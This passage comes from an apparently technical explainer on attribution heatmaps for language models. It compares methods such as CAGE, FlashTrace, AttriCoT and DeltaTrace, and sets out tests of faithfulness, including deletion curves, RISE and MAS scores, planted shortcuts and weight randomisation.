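where I is the identity matrix. A holds the direct influences, A² the paths through one intermediate token, and so on. The series ends because tokens depend only on earlier tokens. The prompt scores in each response token's row of Y sum to 1. The paper also gives a shorter formula that, taken literally, leaves out paths with more than one intermediate token, so the matrix version is the one to use.

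Steps 2 and 3 keep the calculation stable. Walker and Ewetz explain that without them, the values can explode or flip sign as they pass along the graph. But these steps also discard information. A CAGE map can't show that a word counted against the answer. It also doesn't show how strong an influence was, because raw scores of 4 and 1 become 0.8 and 0.2, and so do scores of 0.004 and 0.001.

The multiplication also relies on the strong assumption that an answer which uses a sentence uses all of it. Suppose a sentence in the reasoning gives a passenger's name and a departure time, and the answer uses only the time. CAGE still assigns some credit to the name in the prompt, because the graph records only that the answer used the sentence. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as an abstraction for tracing influence and don't claim that it describes the model's internal computation.

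The CAGE paper tested the method on four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It scored whole sentences to save computation and used five underlying methods, including leave-one-out removal, ReAGent and integrated gradients. The models had to solve school mathematics problems, answer questions that combine several facts, or list three facts out of nine. In deletion tests, which remove the highest-scoring sentences first and record how fast the response's probability falls, CAGE beat the direct map in all 120 comparisons. It improved scores by an average of 16% on the mathematics problems and 11% on the other tasks, but the gains varied widely. On Qwen3 8B, CAGE with leave-one-out scores lowered the RISE score (lower is better) for the multi-fact questions from 0.305 to 0.230, while with another removal method it lowered the score for listing facts only from 0.185 to 0.184.

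The abstract's figure of "up to 40%" for average gains comes from a different test. Walker and Ewetz inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." among the sentences of the mathematics problems and counted how many of the real sentences received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. This is a poor test because a map can get a perfect score without distinguishing the real sentences from the filler. In the example they show, the two alternate. With four real sentences and three fillers, a map that scored all seven equally would give each real sentence 1/7 of the credit, which is above the lower limit of 1/8 (half of 1/4). The deletion results are much better evidence for CAGE.

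A smaller experiment on Qwen3 8B checked whether making the scores sum to 1 helps. With leave-one-out scores, this step improved the RISE score from 0.212 to 0.186, compared with 0.241 for the direct map. With scores that combine attention and integrated gradients, the step made the result slightly worse, from 0.346 to 0.351. The step therefore seems useful for removal methods, but it doesn't help in every case, as Walker and Ewetz claim.

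*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) builds a similar graph from attention weights but follows influence forwards, from the question to the answer. The total influence doesn't stay constant in that direction, because a token that many later tokens attend to can pass on more influence than it received. The method therefore reweights the connections to conserve the influence that ends at the answer.

### FlashTrace

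CAGE needs a separate set of scores for each part of the response, which is slow for a response of 5,000 tokens. FlashTrace, the method of Pan and colleagues, treats many output tokens as a single target. It builds on Information Flow Routes, which gives a contribution z to a list of numbers y the score

proximity(z, y) = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁)

where ‖y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in y. If y is (4, 2) and z is (3, 0), the score is 6 − 3 = 3, because taking z away would halve the size of y.

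To explain several output tokens together, FlashTrace adds up their lists and adds up each earlier token's contributions to those output tokens. Most of the speed comes from a shortcut in the second sum. Within an attention head, an earlier token contributes the same vector to every output position, multiplied by a different attention weight. If three answer tokens attend to "9:40" with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the software can add the weights and multiply the vector once by 0.6. The number of time-consuming vector calculations therefore doesn't depend on the length of the output.

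FlashTrace follows influence through the reasoning in a few passes:

1. Score the prompt and reasoning tokens for their contribution to the final answer, as shares that sum to at most 1.
2. Make the reasoning tokens the new target, weighting each by its score from step 1, and score the earlier tokens again.
3. Multiply the new prompt scores by ρ, the share of credit that went to the reasoning in step 1, and add them to the prompt scores from step 1.

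With the shares from the train example, ρ is 0.8, and the result is 0.28 for "24-hour" and 0.72 for "9:40", the same as with CAGE. In longer reasoning, part of the credit in step 2 goes to other reasoning tokens. If half of it did, 0.4 of the total (0.8 × 0.5) would not reach the prompt. Further passes would recover some of this, but Pan and colleagues use only one pass through the reasoning in their main experiments.

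*Tokengeist* (2026) applies the same kind of recursion to conversations with AI agents. It treats each turn as a unit and always gives full weight to the link between a tool's result and the call that produced it.

Pan and colleagues' strongest result is FlashTrace's speed. For a 5,000-token output with a 100-token prompt, FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds on a machine with five A800 graphics cards. Running Information Flow Routes on one output token at a time took more than 38 minutes.

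The evidence that tracing through the reasoning improves the map is much weaker. On MoreHopQA, a set of questions that require several steps, FlashTrace's RISE score was 0.127 with no pass through the reasoning, 0.128 with one and 0.133 with three. Its MAS score, which also takes the sizes of the scores into account, improved from 0.209 to 0.205 with one pass and went back to 0.209 with three (lower is better on both measures). Pan and colleagues call the effect of the first pass significant, but these differences are tiny. Even with no pass, FlashTrace did better on RISE than Information Flow Routes, which scored 0.146 on the same questions, so its advantage there seems to come from combining the answer tokens.

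The comparison also depends on which tokens are ranked. On four variable-tracking tasks, Pan and colleagues found 51% to 76% of the relevant tokens in the top 10% of FlashTrace's ranking, and no more than 25% in the top 10% of any other method's. Liang and colleagues later ran the methods on the same tasks but ranked only the tokens in the passage. On the task with three parallel chains of variables, the share rose from 14% to 81% for Information Flow Routes and from 21% to 83% for AttnLRP, both above FlashTrace's 72%. Presumably, both methods had assigned much of their attribution to other parts of the prompt, such as the question. Someone who only wants to find the relevant part of a document may therefore do as well with an older method, if they rank only the document's tokens.

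### AttriCoT

AttriCoT, from Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, applies removal to the reasoning as well as the prompt. It needs only the probabilities the model gives to a supplied text:

1. Split the prompt and the response into units, such as sentences or reasoning steps.
2. Remove one unit, run the model on the remaining text, and record the average log-probability per token of each later response unit.
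3. Put the unit back and repeat for all the others.
4. For each response unit, fit a linear model that predicts its log-probability from which earlier units are present. The weights are the scores.

This takes S + T runs plus one for the full text, where S is the number of units in the prompt and T is the number in the response, because each run measures the effect on every later unit. For a prompt of 5 sentences and a response of 41 units, 47 runs give 1,025 scores, one for each response unit paired with each unit before it.

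The standard version removes only one unit at a time, so an ordinary linear fit exactly reproduces the measured falls in log-probability and gives the same scores as leave-one-out. These scores therefore miss information that is stated twice, which matters because reasoning is often repetitive. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* uses integrated gradients to score segments of reasoning and reports that only a small fraction of them contribute meaningfully to the answer.

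Wei and colleagues also tried doubling the number of runs by removing random pairs of units too. This can detect some repetition, but in a text of 46 units it tries only 46 of the 1,035 possible pairs. It improved the results by less than 1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

They tested AttriCoT on five sets of problems, using four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. For each response unit, they removed up to 20% of the earlier units, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how far the response unit's log-probability fell. Among methods that use a similar number of runs, the standard version of AttriCoT caused the largest fall in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and problem set. Its closest competitor was Thought Anchors, a 2025 method that masks one sentence at a time and measures the change in the probabilities of all possible next tokens. On GSM8K,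 AttriCoT's lead over the better version of Thought Anchors ranged from 3% to 19%. Some lead is unsurprising because AttriCoT ranks units by the same quantity that the test measures.

Asking a language model to rank the units by importance worked much worse. For one Llama model's reasoning on GSM8K, the best ranking by a language model came from GPT-OSS 120B, a much larger model, and scored 136, compared with 231 for AttriCoT (higher is better). This is a good reason to measure how parts of a text affect an answer, when possible, rather than ask a chatbot which parts determined it.

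Wei and colleagues also used the scores to study when a model relies on the prompt. The prompt mattered most for the first few steps of reasoning, then less, and then more again somewhere between half and four-fifths of the way through. They suggest that the models were going back to the question to check an answer, but they have not yet tested this.

AttriCoT scores measure direct effects. Removing "9:40" leaves "21:40" in the reasoning, so "9:40" still gets almost no credit for the final answer. However, its score for the reasoning step would be high, and CAGE could use AttriCoT's table of scores to link "9:40" to the final answer through that step.

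### DeltaTrace

Another solution is to explain the log-probability of the whole response, reasoning and answer together. In the train example, removing "9:40" makes "That is 21:40" much less likely, even though the final "21:40" remains easy to predict. "9:40" therefore gets a high score, and there is no need to trace a path through the reasoning.

DeltaTrace, which Liang and colleagues published as a preprint in October 2026, uses this target. It runs the model twice with the same stored response, once after the original prompt and once after the reference input. A backward pass then divides ΔF, the difference in the response's log-probability between the two runs, among the prompt tokens.

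An ordinary backward pass uses derivatives, which describe only tiny changes. DeltaTrace replaces each derivative with the slope between the two runs:

slope = (h₁ − h₀) / (a₁ − a₀)

Here a is the input to one operation in the network and h is its output. 0 marks the reference run and 1 marks the original. Suppose the operation squares its input, which is 1 in the reference run and 3 in the original. The output then rises from 1 to 9, a change of 8. Using the derivative at 3, which is 6, predicts a change of 6 × 2 = 12, while using the slope between the runs, which is 4, gives the correct change of 4 × 2 = 8.

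In the earlier example of the two damning phrases, both gradients are zero. The sum goes from 0 to 2 while the output goes from 0 to 1, so the slope is 0.5 and each phrase gets 0.5. Integrated gradients gives the same result but takes many steps.

When an operation multiplies two numbers that both change, DeltaTrace credits each number with its own change times the average of the other's old and new values. For example, if an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and a value from 2 to 4, their product rises by 1.6. DeltaTrace credits 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 of this to the weight and 2 × 0.35 = 0.7 to the value. It therefore credits changes in attention, unlike methods that hold attention fixed.

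At the input, the method multiplies the slopes by the change in each token's embedding and adds up the products to get the token's score. The scores can be positive or negative and sum to ΔF, so adding up the scores in a sentence gives that sentence's share of the change. A total of 0.7 means the response's probability roughly doubles. Different divisions among the tokens can give the same total, and, as with layer-wise relevance propagation, the division can depend on how the program groups its multiplications.

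Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with six other methods on Qwen3 8B, using 1,243 examples that Pan and colleagues had released. It had the best RISE score on 10 of 13 tasks and the best MAS score on 11. These are some of the results for FlashTrace and DeltaTrace (lower is better):

| Task | RISE, FlashTrace | RISE, DeltaTrace | MAS, FlashTrace | MAS, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the numbers for 2 names | 0.068 | 0.072 | 0.163 | 0.118 |
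| Find the numbers for 4 names | 0.113 | 0.145 | 0.194 | 0.201 |
| Find the numbers for 8 names | 0.352 | 0.429 | 0.427 | 0.605 |
| Find 8 numbers for one name | 0.183 | 0.116 | 0.248 | 0.172 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 0.349 | 0.232 | 0.446 | 0.332 |
| Multi-step questions (MoreHopQA) | 0.128 | 0.070 | 0.205 | 0.155 |

DeltaTrace did worse than FlashTrace on RISE in all three tasks that ask about several names, and on MAS in the two with four and eight names. Its disadvantage grew with the number of names. Yet on the task with eight names, the 10% of tokens it ranked highest contained 14% of the relevant text, compared with 8% for FlashTrace. Liang and colleagues don't explain why the two kinds of test give different results.

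DeltaTrace's gains on MATH and MoreHopQA are large, but the deletion tests suit it particularly well. They overwrite prompt tokens with the end-of-sequence token and measure how the log-probability of the whole response changes, which is the same change that DeltaTrace divides up. FlashTrace starts from the final answer, so it explains a somewhat different quantity.

The two methods use similar amounts of time and memory. Over 16 examples, DeltaTrace took 11.40 seconds and FlashTrace with one pass through the reasoning took 12.16, or about 0.7 and 0.8 seconds per example. Peak memory was 18.76 GB for DeltaTrace and 21.49 GB for FlashTrace. However, DeltaTrace needs a rule for each kind of operation in the network, so a new model design may require new code.

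### The limit of scoring a stored response

All four methods start from a response that the model has already written. They explain why that text was likely after that prompt, but they can't show what the model would have written after a different prompt. If we delete "9:40" and score the stored response, we learn that "21:40" became unlikely. The score would be the same whether the model would have answered the edited prompt by asking for the time, guessing one or refusing to answer.

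Scoring a sentence by how much its deletion lowers the log-probability of a stored response can make the sentence look more important to the answer than it is. Suppose the model's reasoning quotes a sentence from the prompt word for word. Deleting the sentence might lower the log-probability of the stored response by 12, making that exact text about 160,000 times less likely. But the model might still reach the same answer in 95 of 100 new responses by using other evidence (these numbers are invented). The high score correctly measures the sentence's effect on the stored text, but it doesn't show whether the answer depends on the sentence.

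The opposite error occurs when the target is only the final answer and the stored reasoning stays in place. "9:40" then looks unimportant, although the model would probably give a different answer if it had to write its reasoning again without "9:40". CAGE and FlashTrace reduce this error by passing credit through the reasoning, but they trace only the reasoning that the model happened to write, and that text may leave out part of the computation behind the answer.

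Finding out what the model would have written without a given sentence requires generating new responses, which takes significantly more compute, according to Wei and colleagues. For a prompt of 40 sentences, 20 new responses per deleted sentence would add up to 800, while leave-one-out scoring of a stored response takes 41 runs. A practical compromise is to score the stored response first and generate new ones only for the few sentences with the highest scores. Testing three sentences this way takes 80 responses, including 20 for the original prompt, and shows directly whether the final answer changes.

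## Testing whether a heatmap is faithful

Two heatmaps of the same output can give the same word very different scores. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares four heatmaps of one film review, all made for the same BERT classifier. The word "eastwood" got the highest score of any word with gradient length, the lowest with input times gradient and with LIME, and a middling one with integrated gradients. A developer who suspects that the classifier reacts to famous names could find one heatmap that supports the suspicion and another that contradicts it.

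Some disagreement between heatmaps is legitimate because the methods define a contribution differently. But we can't tell which heatmaps match what the model used by how sensible their highlights look. Faithfulness tests instead change the prompt or the model and check whether the results fit the scores.

### The deletion test

The most common test removes the highest-scoring tokens first. If the map is right, the target should fall quickly:

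1. Rank the prompt's tokens by attribution score, highest first.
2. Measure the target F on the full prompt, and again with all the ranked tokens blanked (for example, overwritten with the end-of-sequence token).
3. Starting from the full prompt, blank the tokens in order, perhaps 5% at a time, and measure the target after each step.
4. Rescale each value to f = (F − F_blank) / (F_full − F_blank), so that the curve starts at 1 and ends at 0.
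5. Compute the area under the curve. With n equal steps, this is (1/n) × Σₖ (fₖ₋₁ + fₖ)/2.

This area is the RISE score, and a lower score is better. It is named after a 2018 method for images, not the 2026 attribution method also called RISE.

Suppose a prompt has three tokens, A, B and C (all numbers invented). One map ranks them in that order and another ranks them in reverse:

| Order of removal | Nothing removed | 1 token | 2 tokens | All 3 | RISE score |
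|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.37 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 |

For the top row, the area is (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.1)/3 = 0.37. We can judge this score by comparing it with the average over random removal orders. If removing B alone leaves 0.8 and removing A and C leaves 0.3, the six possible orders average 0.53, so 0.37 is clearly better than chance. A real prompt has far too many orders to list, but averaging about twenty random ones gives a fair estimate.

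DeYoung and colleagues' 2020 ERASER benchmark made comprehensiveness and sufficiency standard metrics for text. Both use a single point instead of the whole curve. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the target after removing the top-ranked tokens, and sufficiency is the fall after keeping only those tokens. In the example, removing A lowers the target from 1 to 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.6. Keeping only A, by removing B and C, lowers the target to 0.7, so sufficiency is 0.3. A good map has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, although some papers reverse the sufficiency scale so that higher is better.

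The two measures can disagree for good reasons. If a letter states the due date twice, either sentence is sufficient alone, but removing just one doesn't change the answer. When an answer requires combining two facts, neither is sufficient alone, but removing either one makes the answer wrong.

None of these measures takes the sizes of the scores into account once they have set the order. Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) does. Liang and colleagues compute it by setting negative scores to zero and finding r, the share of the total score that belongs to tokens not yet removed. They then replace each value f on the curve with f + |r − f|, cap it at 1, rescale the curve to run from 0 to 1 and take the area. Three maps that all rank the tokens A, B, C therefore get different results:

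| Scores for A, B, C | Share r after each removal | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.20, 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.60, 0.25, 0 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.10, 0.04, 0 | 0.37 | 0.52 |

The top map matches the falls exactly and gets no penalty. The middle map gives A too little credit, and the bottom one gives it too much. MAS uses only shares, so multiplying every score by ten changes nothing. It also can't be used to check whether a blue word counted against the answer.

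Implementation details can matter as much as the choice of measure. The code that Liang and colleagues used limits f to between 0 and 1 and doesn't let the curve rise again after a fall. If a half-blanked prompt makes the stored response even less likely than a fully blanked one does, the curve drops to 0 and stays there. The map then gets an excellent RISE score because the blanking broke the prompt early.

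### Why blanked text is a problem

A page with half its words overwritten is much further out of distribution than a prompt with a single blank. The model may process a run of end-of-sequence tokens in mid-sentence as the end of one document and the start of another. If blanking "very little positive" lowers the target by 0.6, and blanking an equally long but irrelevant phrase lowers it by 0.5, then most of the drop is unrelated to the meaning of the words.

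Comparing two maps on the same prompt doesn't cancel this effect, because blanking the words each map highlights may damage the text in different ways. Blanking whole phrases leaves long gaps, while blanking scattered words leaves most sentences readable. The result also depends on what replaces the blanked words. In the tests of the Jacobian Scopes on Gemma-3 1B, the Fisher Scope's large lead over integrated gradients disappeared when padding tokens were used instead of zeros.

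One response is to retrain the model on damaged inputs so that they resemble its training data. In ROAR ("remove and retrain"), Hooker and colleagues (2019) blanked the part of every training image that an attribution method scored highest, trained a new classifier on the damaged images and measured its accuracy. A large drop in accuracy meant that the method had found information the classifier needed. Several popular methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than random scores.

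ROAR avoids the problem of unfamiliar blanks by retraining the model, but this means it no longer tests the original model. Suppose a classifier relies on the word "dull" and ignores "tedious", although the two words usually appear together. A faithful map highlights "dull". When "dull" is removed, the retrained classifier learns to use "tedious" and stays accurate, so the faithful map fails the test. ROAR therefore measures whether other information in the data can replace what was removed, not whether the original model used it. It is also impractical for large language models, because every method and every level of removal requires retraining.

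Another reply is to train the model on masked text from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present Steerling-8B, which learns by restoring words that random masks have hidden. The share of masked words varies from none to all during training, so the mask is a familiar sign that a word is missing. They also propose a definition of faithfulness with two conditions. It is relative to a stated set of interventions, such as replacing one token with a mask:

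- **Agreement.** The scores predict what each intervention does. If Δℓ is the observed change in the output's logit and Δℓ̂ is the change one would predict from the scores alone, then |Δℓ − Δℓ̂| ≤ ξ, where ξ is a tolerance chosen in advance.
- **Validity.** The model's training covered the altered inputs, so its response to them is meaningful.

The conditions separate two faults that deletion tests mix together. Madsen and colleagues argue that gradients tend to fail the agreement condition because they describe the effect of tiny changes, while people want to know the effect of removing a word. Removal methods tend to fail the validity condition because the zeros or arbitrary blanks they put in place of words are out-of-distribution.

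Whether a heatmap is faithful depends on which interventions the test includes. Leave-one-out scores exactly match the effect of removing a single token, because that is how they are calculated. But when a due date is stated twice, both copies score zero, which wrongly predicts that removing both will change nothing. The map is faithful for single removals but badly unfaithful for joint ones, so a claim that it is faithful should state which kind it covers.

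Even for Steerling-8B, which was trained on masked text, the inputs in a deletion test remain somewhat unusual, because the test blanks the most informative words first, whereas the training masks fall at random. More importantly, most models that people want to explain were not trained this way. An existing model can be fine-tuned with masks, but the heatmap then explains the fine-tuned model rather than the original. Training a new model with masks sacrifices some capability, though apparently not a prohibitive amount. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

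### Soft removal and the random map

Another way to limit the damage is to use soft measures like the ones with which Zhao and Shan tested ReAGent. In the version that Huang and Chan use, a token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of keeping its embedding and a 20% chance of having it replaced by zeros. For comprehensiveness the chances are reversed. The measures then compare the model's next-token probabilities p on the original text with its probabilities p′ on the damaged text, using the Hellinger distance:

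H = (1/√2) × √( Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √pᵢ′)² )

Let H₀ be the distance when every embedding is zero. Soft sufficiency is (H₀ − H)/H₀, with negative values set to zero, and soft comprehensiveness is H/H₀. Higher scores are better for both. If H₀ is 0.4 and keeping the high-scoring tokens gives a distance of 0.1, soft sufficiency is 0.75.

The test is less soft than it seems, because each damaged text still consists of intact tokens and zeroed ones. It differs from the model's training data as much as a text with the same number of tokens blanked in the usual way.

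Huang and Chan found a worse fault, which is that a map with higher scores keeps more of the text. They tested Llama-3.1 8B on IMDb, a collection of film reviews, and included a map of uniform random scores as a control:

| Map | Expected number of words kept | Soft sufficiency | Soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Gradient length | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
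| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Attention in the last layer | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Value Zeroing (a removal method) | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

Random scores beat every standard method on sufficiency, evidently because they kept more words, and a model given 80 words of a review can classify it better than one given 20. Only Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own combination of attention and gradients, did slightly better, and it also kept many words. Zhao and Shan's comparison used the same measures to rank ReAGent ahead of seven other methods, so that result is less certain than it seemed.

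The correction makes every map keep the same expected share π of the text. It raises each score s to a power α, chosen so that

(1/m) × Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of tokens. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01 average 0.29. With α = 0.5, they become 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.45. The order stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test with π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

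The correction can't raise a score of exactly zero, because zero to any positive power is still zero. If a method gives half the tokens a score of zero, its map can't keep more than half the text at any α. The transformed scores also differ from the ones a reader sees, so the corrected measure is a more reliable test of the order of the tokens than of the sizes of their scores.

The first version of the paper gives these corrected results, averaged over three classification datasets and two text-generation datasets:

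| Map | Llama-3.1 8B, sufficiency | Llama-3.1 8B, comprehensiveness | Mistral 7B, sufficiency | Mistral 7B, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.401 | 1.115 | 0.383 | 0.491 |
| Random | 0.379 | 1.078 | 0.333 | 0.548 |
| Gradient length | 0.339 | 0.756 | 0.348 | 0.405 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.339 | 0.906 | 0.335 | 0.399 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.331 | 0.872 | 0.310 | 0.373 |
| Input times gradient | 0.329 | 0.974 | 0.334 | 0.401 |
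| Layer gradient times activation | 0.328 | 0.793 | 0.334 | 0.399 |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.278 | 0.430 | 0.307 | 0.354 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.221 | 0.706 | 0.237 | 0.249 |

On Llama, every method except Grad-ELLM scored below random on both measures. On Mistral, four standard methods beat random on sufficiency, three of them by at most 0.002, and no method beat random on comprehensiveness.

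The measure itself may be partly at fault. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, random removal got a comprehensiveness score of 2.38 on Llama, meaning that zeroing some of the words moved the output more than twice as far as zeroing all of them. Such a large shift can hardly reflect how much those words contributed to the answer, and the model seems to be reacting to broken input. BoolQ alone accounts for almost half of the random map's average on Llama.

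The standard methods do better in a later version of the paper. On Llama-3.1 70B, the random map came last on sufficiency, with 0.510 against 0.590 to 0.619 for the others. On comprehensiveness, it scored 0.377 and still beat integrated gradients (0.366), DeepLIFT (0.370) and input times gradient (0.372). The later version no longer claims that Grad-ELLM leads on sufficiency. It also tunes the number of layers Grad-ELLM combines for each model and dataset, using these same measures, which gives Grad-ELLM an advantage over methods with nothing to tune.

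The later version also repeats the test with the attention weights fixed at their values on the original text, so that blanks can't change where the model attends. In this test on Llama-3.1 8B, the random map scored 0.482 on sufficiency, and every other method scored at least 0.506. Fixing the weights limits the damage from unfamiliar input, but the test then doesn't measure any influence a word has by directing the model's attention elsewhere.

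The results differed again under ordinary deletion. Huang and Chan removed tokens in order and measured how readily the model's answer flipped, using three classification datasets. With Llama, every method beat the random map on average, although ReAGent barely did, scoring 0.237 against 0.231 (higher is better). They had limited ReAGent to 32 steps to save computation, but it had taken 244 on average even with the smallest GPT-2 model, so this is not a fair test of the full method.

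### Planted shortcuts

All these tests infer what the model used from its reaction to damaged text. A more direct approach is to arrange things so that we know the answer in advance. Bastings and colleagues teach a classifier a rule of their own choosing and check whether a heatmap reveals it:

1. Invent a shortcut, such as a new token "#0" that marks a negative review and "#1" that marks a positive one.
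2. Insert the shortcut into copies of real training examples and set their labels by the rule. These copies make the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. Test both on examples whose labels depend only on the shortcut.
5. Make heatmaps for the model that learned the shortcut, and see how highly they rank the planted tokens.

Step 4 makes the answer known. The models trained with the shortcut got at least 99.7% of these examples right, while those trained without it got 50%, which is chance. The models could not have worked out the label from anything else in the text. Accuracy on ordinary reviews and comments fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so the models still behaved like normal classifiers on those.

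Some of the shortcuts were harder to spot. In one, "#0" and "#1" predicted the label only if a third token was also present. In another, the order of the two tokens determined the label. Bastings and colleagues also scattered some of these tokens through ordinary examples, without changing the labels, so that the tokens would not be unusual inputs for the model. Real classifiers learn similar rules, such as relying on "3 out of 10" in a film review and largely ignoring the rest.

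They measured precision at k, the share of the k planted tokens that appear in the heatmap's top k, and mean rank, how far down the heatmap's ranking one must go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. If a heatmap ranks two planted tokens 1st and 7th, its precision at 2 is 50% and its rank is 7.

The experiments tested many configurations of gradient length, input times gradient, integrated gradients and LIME on BERT and an older recurrent network. Some of the most popular configurations did badly even on simple shortcuts, while one that earlier work had judged too simplistic did very well on BERT. Settings that papers often don't report, such as the reference input or whether the target was a logit or a probability, could change the results considerably.

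A planted shortcut is an unusually strong and compact clue, so a method that finds it may still fail when the evidence is spread over a whole page. A method that misses the shortcut is unlikely to do better with weaker evidence. The test also requires training a model, although fine-tuning a small open model takes little compute.

### Inserted facts in long texts

For large models, researchers more often hide a sentence such as "The number for Oslo is 48213" in a long irrelevant text, ask the model for the number, and check whether the heatmap highlights the sentence. The number is arbitrary, so a model that gives it correctly must have read it there. Evidence recovery is the share of the inserted tokens that appear near the top when all tokens are ranked by heatmap score.

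A heatmap made of random numbers has an easily calculated score on this test. If we take the top 10% of the tokens, a random ranking recovers 10% of the evidence on average. Liang and colleagues left random scores out of their comparison on Qwen3 8B, but adding this figure changes how the results look:

| Method | 2 names | 4 names | 8 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing tokens | 39.1% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
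| ReAGent | 24.4% | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| Information Flow Routes | 47.1% | 32.8% | 1.2% |
| AttnLRP | 21.5% | 20.4% | 7.6% |
| FlashTrace | 46.3% | 39.6% | 7.7% |
| DeltaTrace | 67.2% | 47.2% | 13.6% |
| Random (calculated) | 10% | 10% | 10% |

When the question asked for the numbers of eight names, only DeltaTrace beat chance. The other methods must have consistently ranked other text above the inserted sentences. DeltaTrace's 13.6% recovery is still poor, although perfect recovery may not have been possible. If the eight sentences made up 20% of the text, the top 10% could contain at most half of them.

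A faithful map can have low recovery. The official evidence is the whole inserted sentence, but the model may need only "Oslo" and "48213". A map that highlights these and leaves "The number for" white scores lower for omitting words the model didn't need.

The model may also not have used the planted text. In the ContextCite experiments, the method seemed to have missed one planted instruction, but when the researchers removed that instruction, the model still refused. Changing the inserted number and seeing whether the answer changes with it can check for this, and is the equivalent of Bastings and colleagues' step 4. The subject-verb test of Arras and colleagues is similar, except that the known answer comes from grammar.

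### Randomising the model's weights

A faithful heatmap depends on what the model learned, so it should change substantially when the model's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomising the weights layer by layer from the output down. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that passes back only positive values, hardly changed even after the upper layers were random. They still clearly outlined the object, although the network could no longer recognise it.

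For a language model, the test involves randomising the upper layers, making the map again for the same prompt and target token, and computing the rank correlation between the old and new scores. A correlation close to 1 means that the map comes mostly from the text or from the network's design. Attention rollout seems likely to give a high correlation, because its scores drift towards the start of the prompt. It would highlight the opening words strongly even in a network that spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens.

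Passing this test is weak evidence that a heatmap is faithful, because a map of fresh random numbers changes every time and so passes perfectly. The test can rule out a method, but choosing among those that pass requires other evidence.

### When the tests disagree

HotpotQA is a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on 48 of them, again with Qwen3 8B. To measure evidence recovery, they ranked sentences by their total positive score, selected up to 30% of the text, and counted a success only if the selection included every official supporting fact. They also ran deletion tests on the same examples:

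| Method | Evidence recovery (higher is better) | RISE (lower is better) | MAS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 87.5% | 0.155 | 0.249 |
| DeltaTrace | 85.4% | 0.028 | 0.100 |
| Information Flow Routes | 85.4% | 0.075 | 0.166 |
| FlashTrace | 75.0% | 0.033 | 0.128 |
| Context Length Probing | 64.6% | 0.101 | 0.190 |
| Removing tokens | 35.4% | 0.133 | 0.220 |
| ReAGent | 35.4% | 0.145 | 0.235 |

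On HotpotQA, AttnLRP has the best evidence recovery but the worst result on both deletion measures. The two kinds of test broadly agree on the other methods. AttnLRP's lead in recovery is one question out of 48, so it is effectively tied for first. Its last place in the deletion tests is harder to dismiss, because the mismatch also appears on larger sets. On 100 puzzles that require following a variable through six steps, AttnLRP recovered 84.6% of the evidence and Information Flow Routes recovered 83.7%, but their RISE scores, where lower is better, were 0.338 and 0.125.

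The results most likely differ because the tests use different units. Recovery adds up the scores in each sentence, which averages out errors between neighbouring words, whereas deletion removes tokens one at a time in exact order of score. A method can find the right sentences and still rank the words within them badly. Recovery also counts only the scores in the passages, so it ignores any high scores a method gives to the question. Deleting whole sentences in the order AttnLRP ranks them would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of unit.

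The recovery figures may also be too generous. People chose the supporting facts based on what a reader would need, but Qwen3 8B may answer some questions from its training instead. In those cases, a map that highlights the supporting facts is plausible but not faithful. The inserted-fact tests avoid this problem by using arbitrary numbers.

The opposite mismatch, seen between DeltaTrace and FlashTrace on questions about several names, also appeared with another model, Qwen3.5 9B. With eight names, DeltaTrace recovered more of the evidence than FlashTrace (14.6% against 10.7%) but had a worse RISE score (0.403 against 0.370). The choice of test should therefore depend on the intended use. Someone looking for the passage behind an answer should give more weight to recovery by sentence, while someone deciding which words to cut from a prompt should give more weight to deletion.

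### A checklist for testing a map

1. Fix the target, the tokens to rank and the unit (token or sentence), and use the same ones for every map.
2. Make about 20 random maps of the same prompt to serve as a control. Give them the same treatment as the real map at every later step.
3. Plant an arbitrary fact in a similar prompt and confirm that changing it changes the answer. Then check that the map ranks it well above chance.
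4. Run the deletion test, and also keep only the top-ranked tokens and measure the target again. Repeat both with a different replacement, such as plain deletion instead of the end-of-sequence token.
5. Look at the random maps' deletion curves. If blanking a random 5% of the tokens destroys most of the target, the text is too damaged for the test to mean much, and removing fewer tokens or whole sentences may help.
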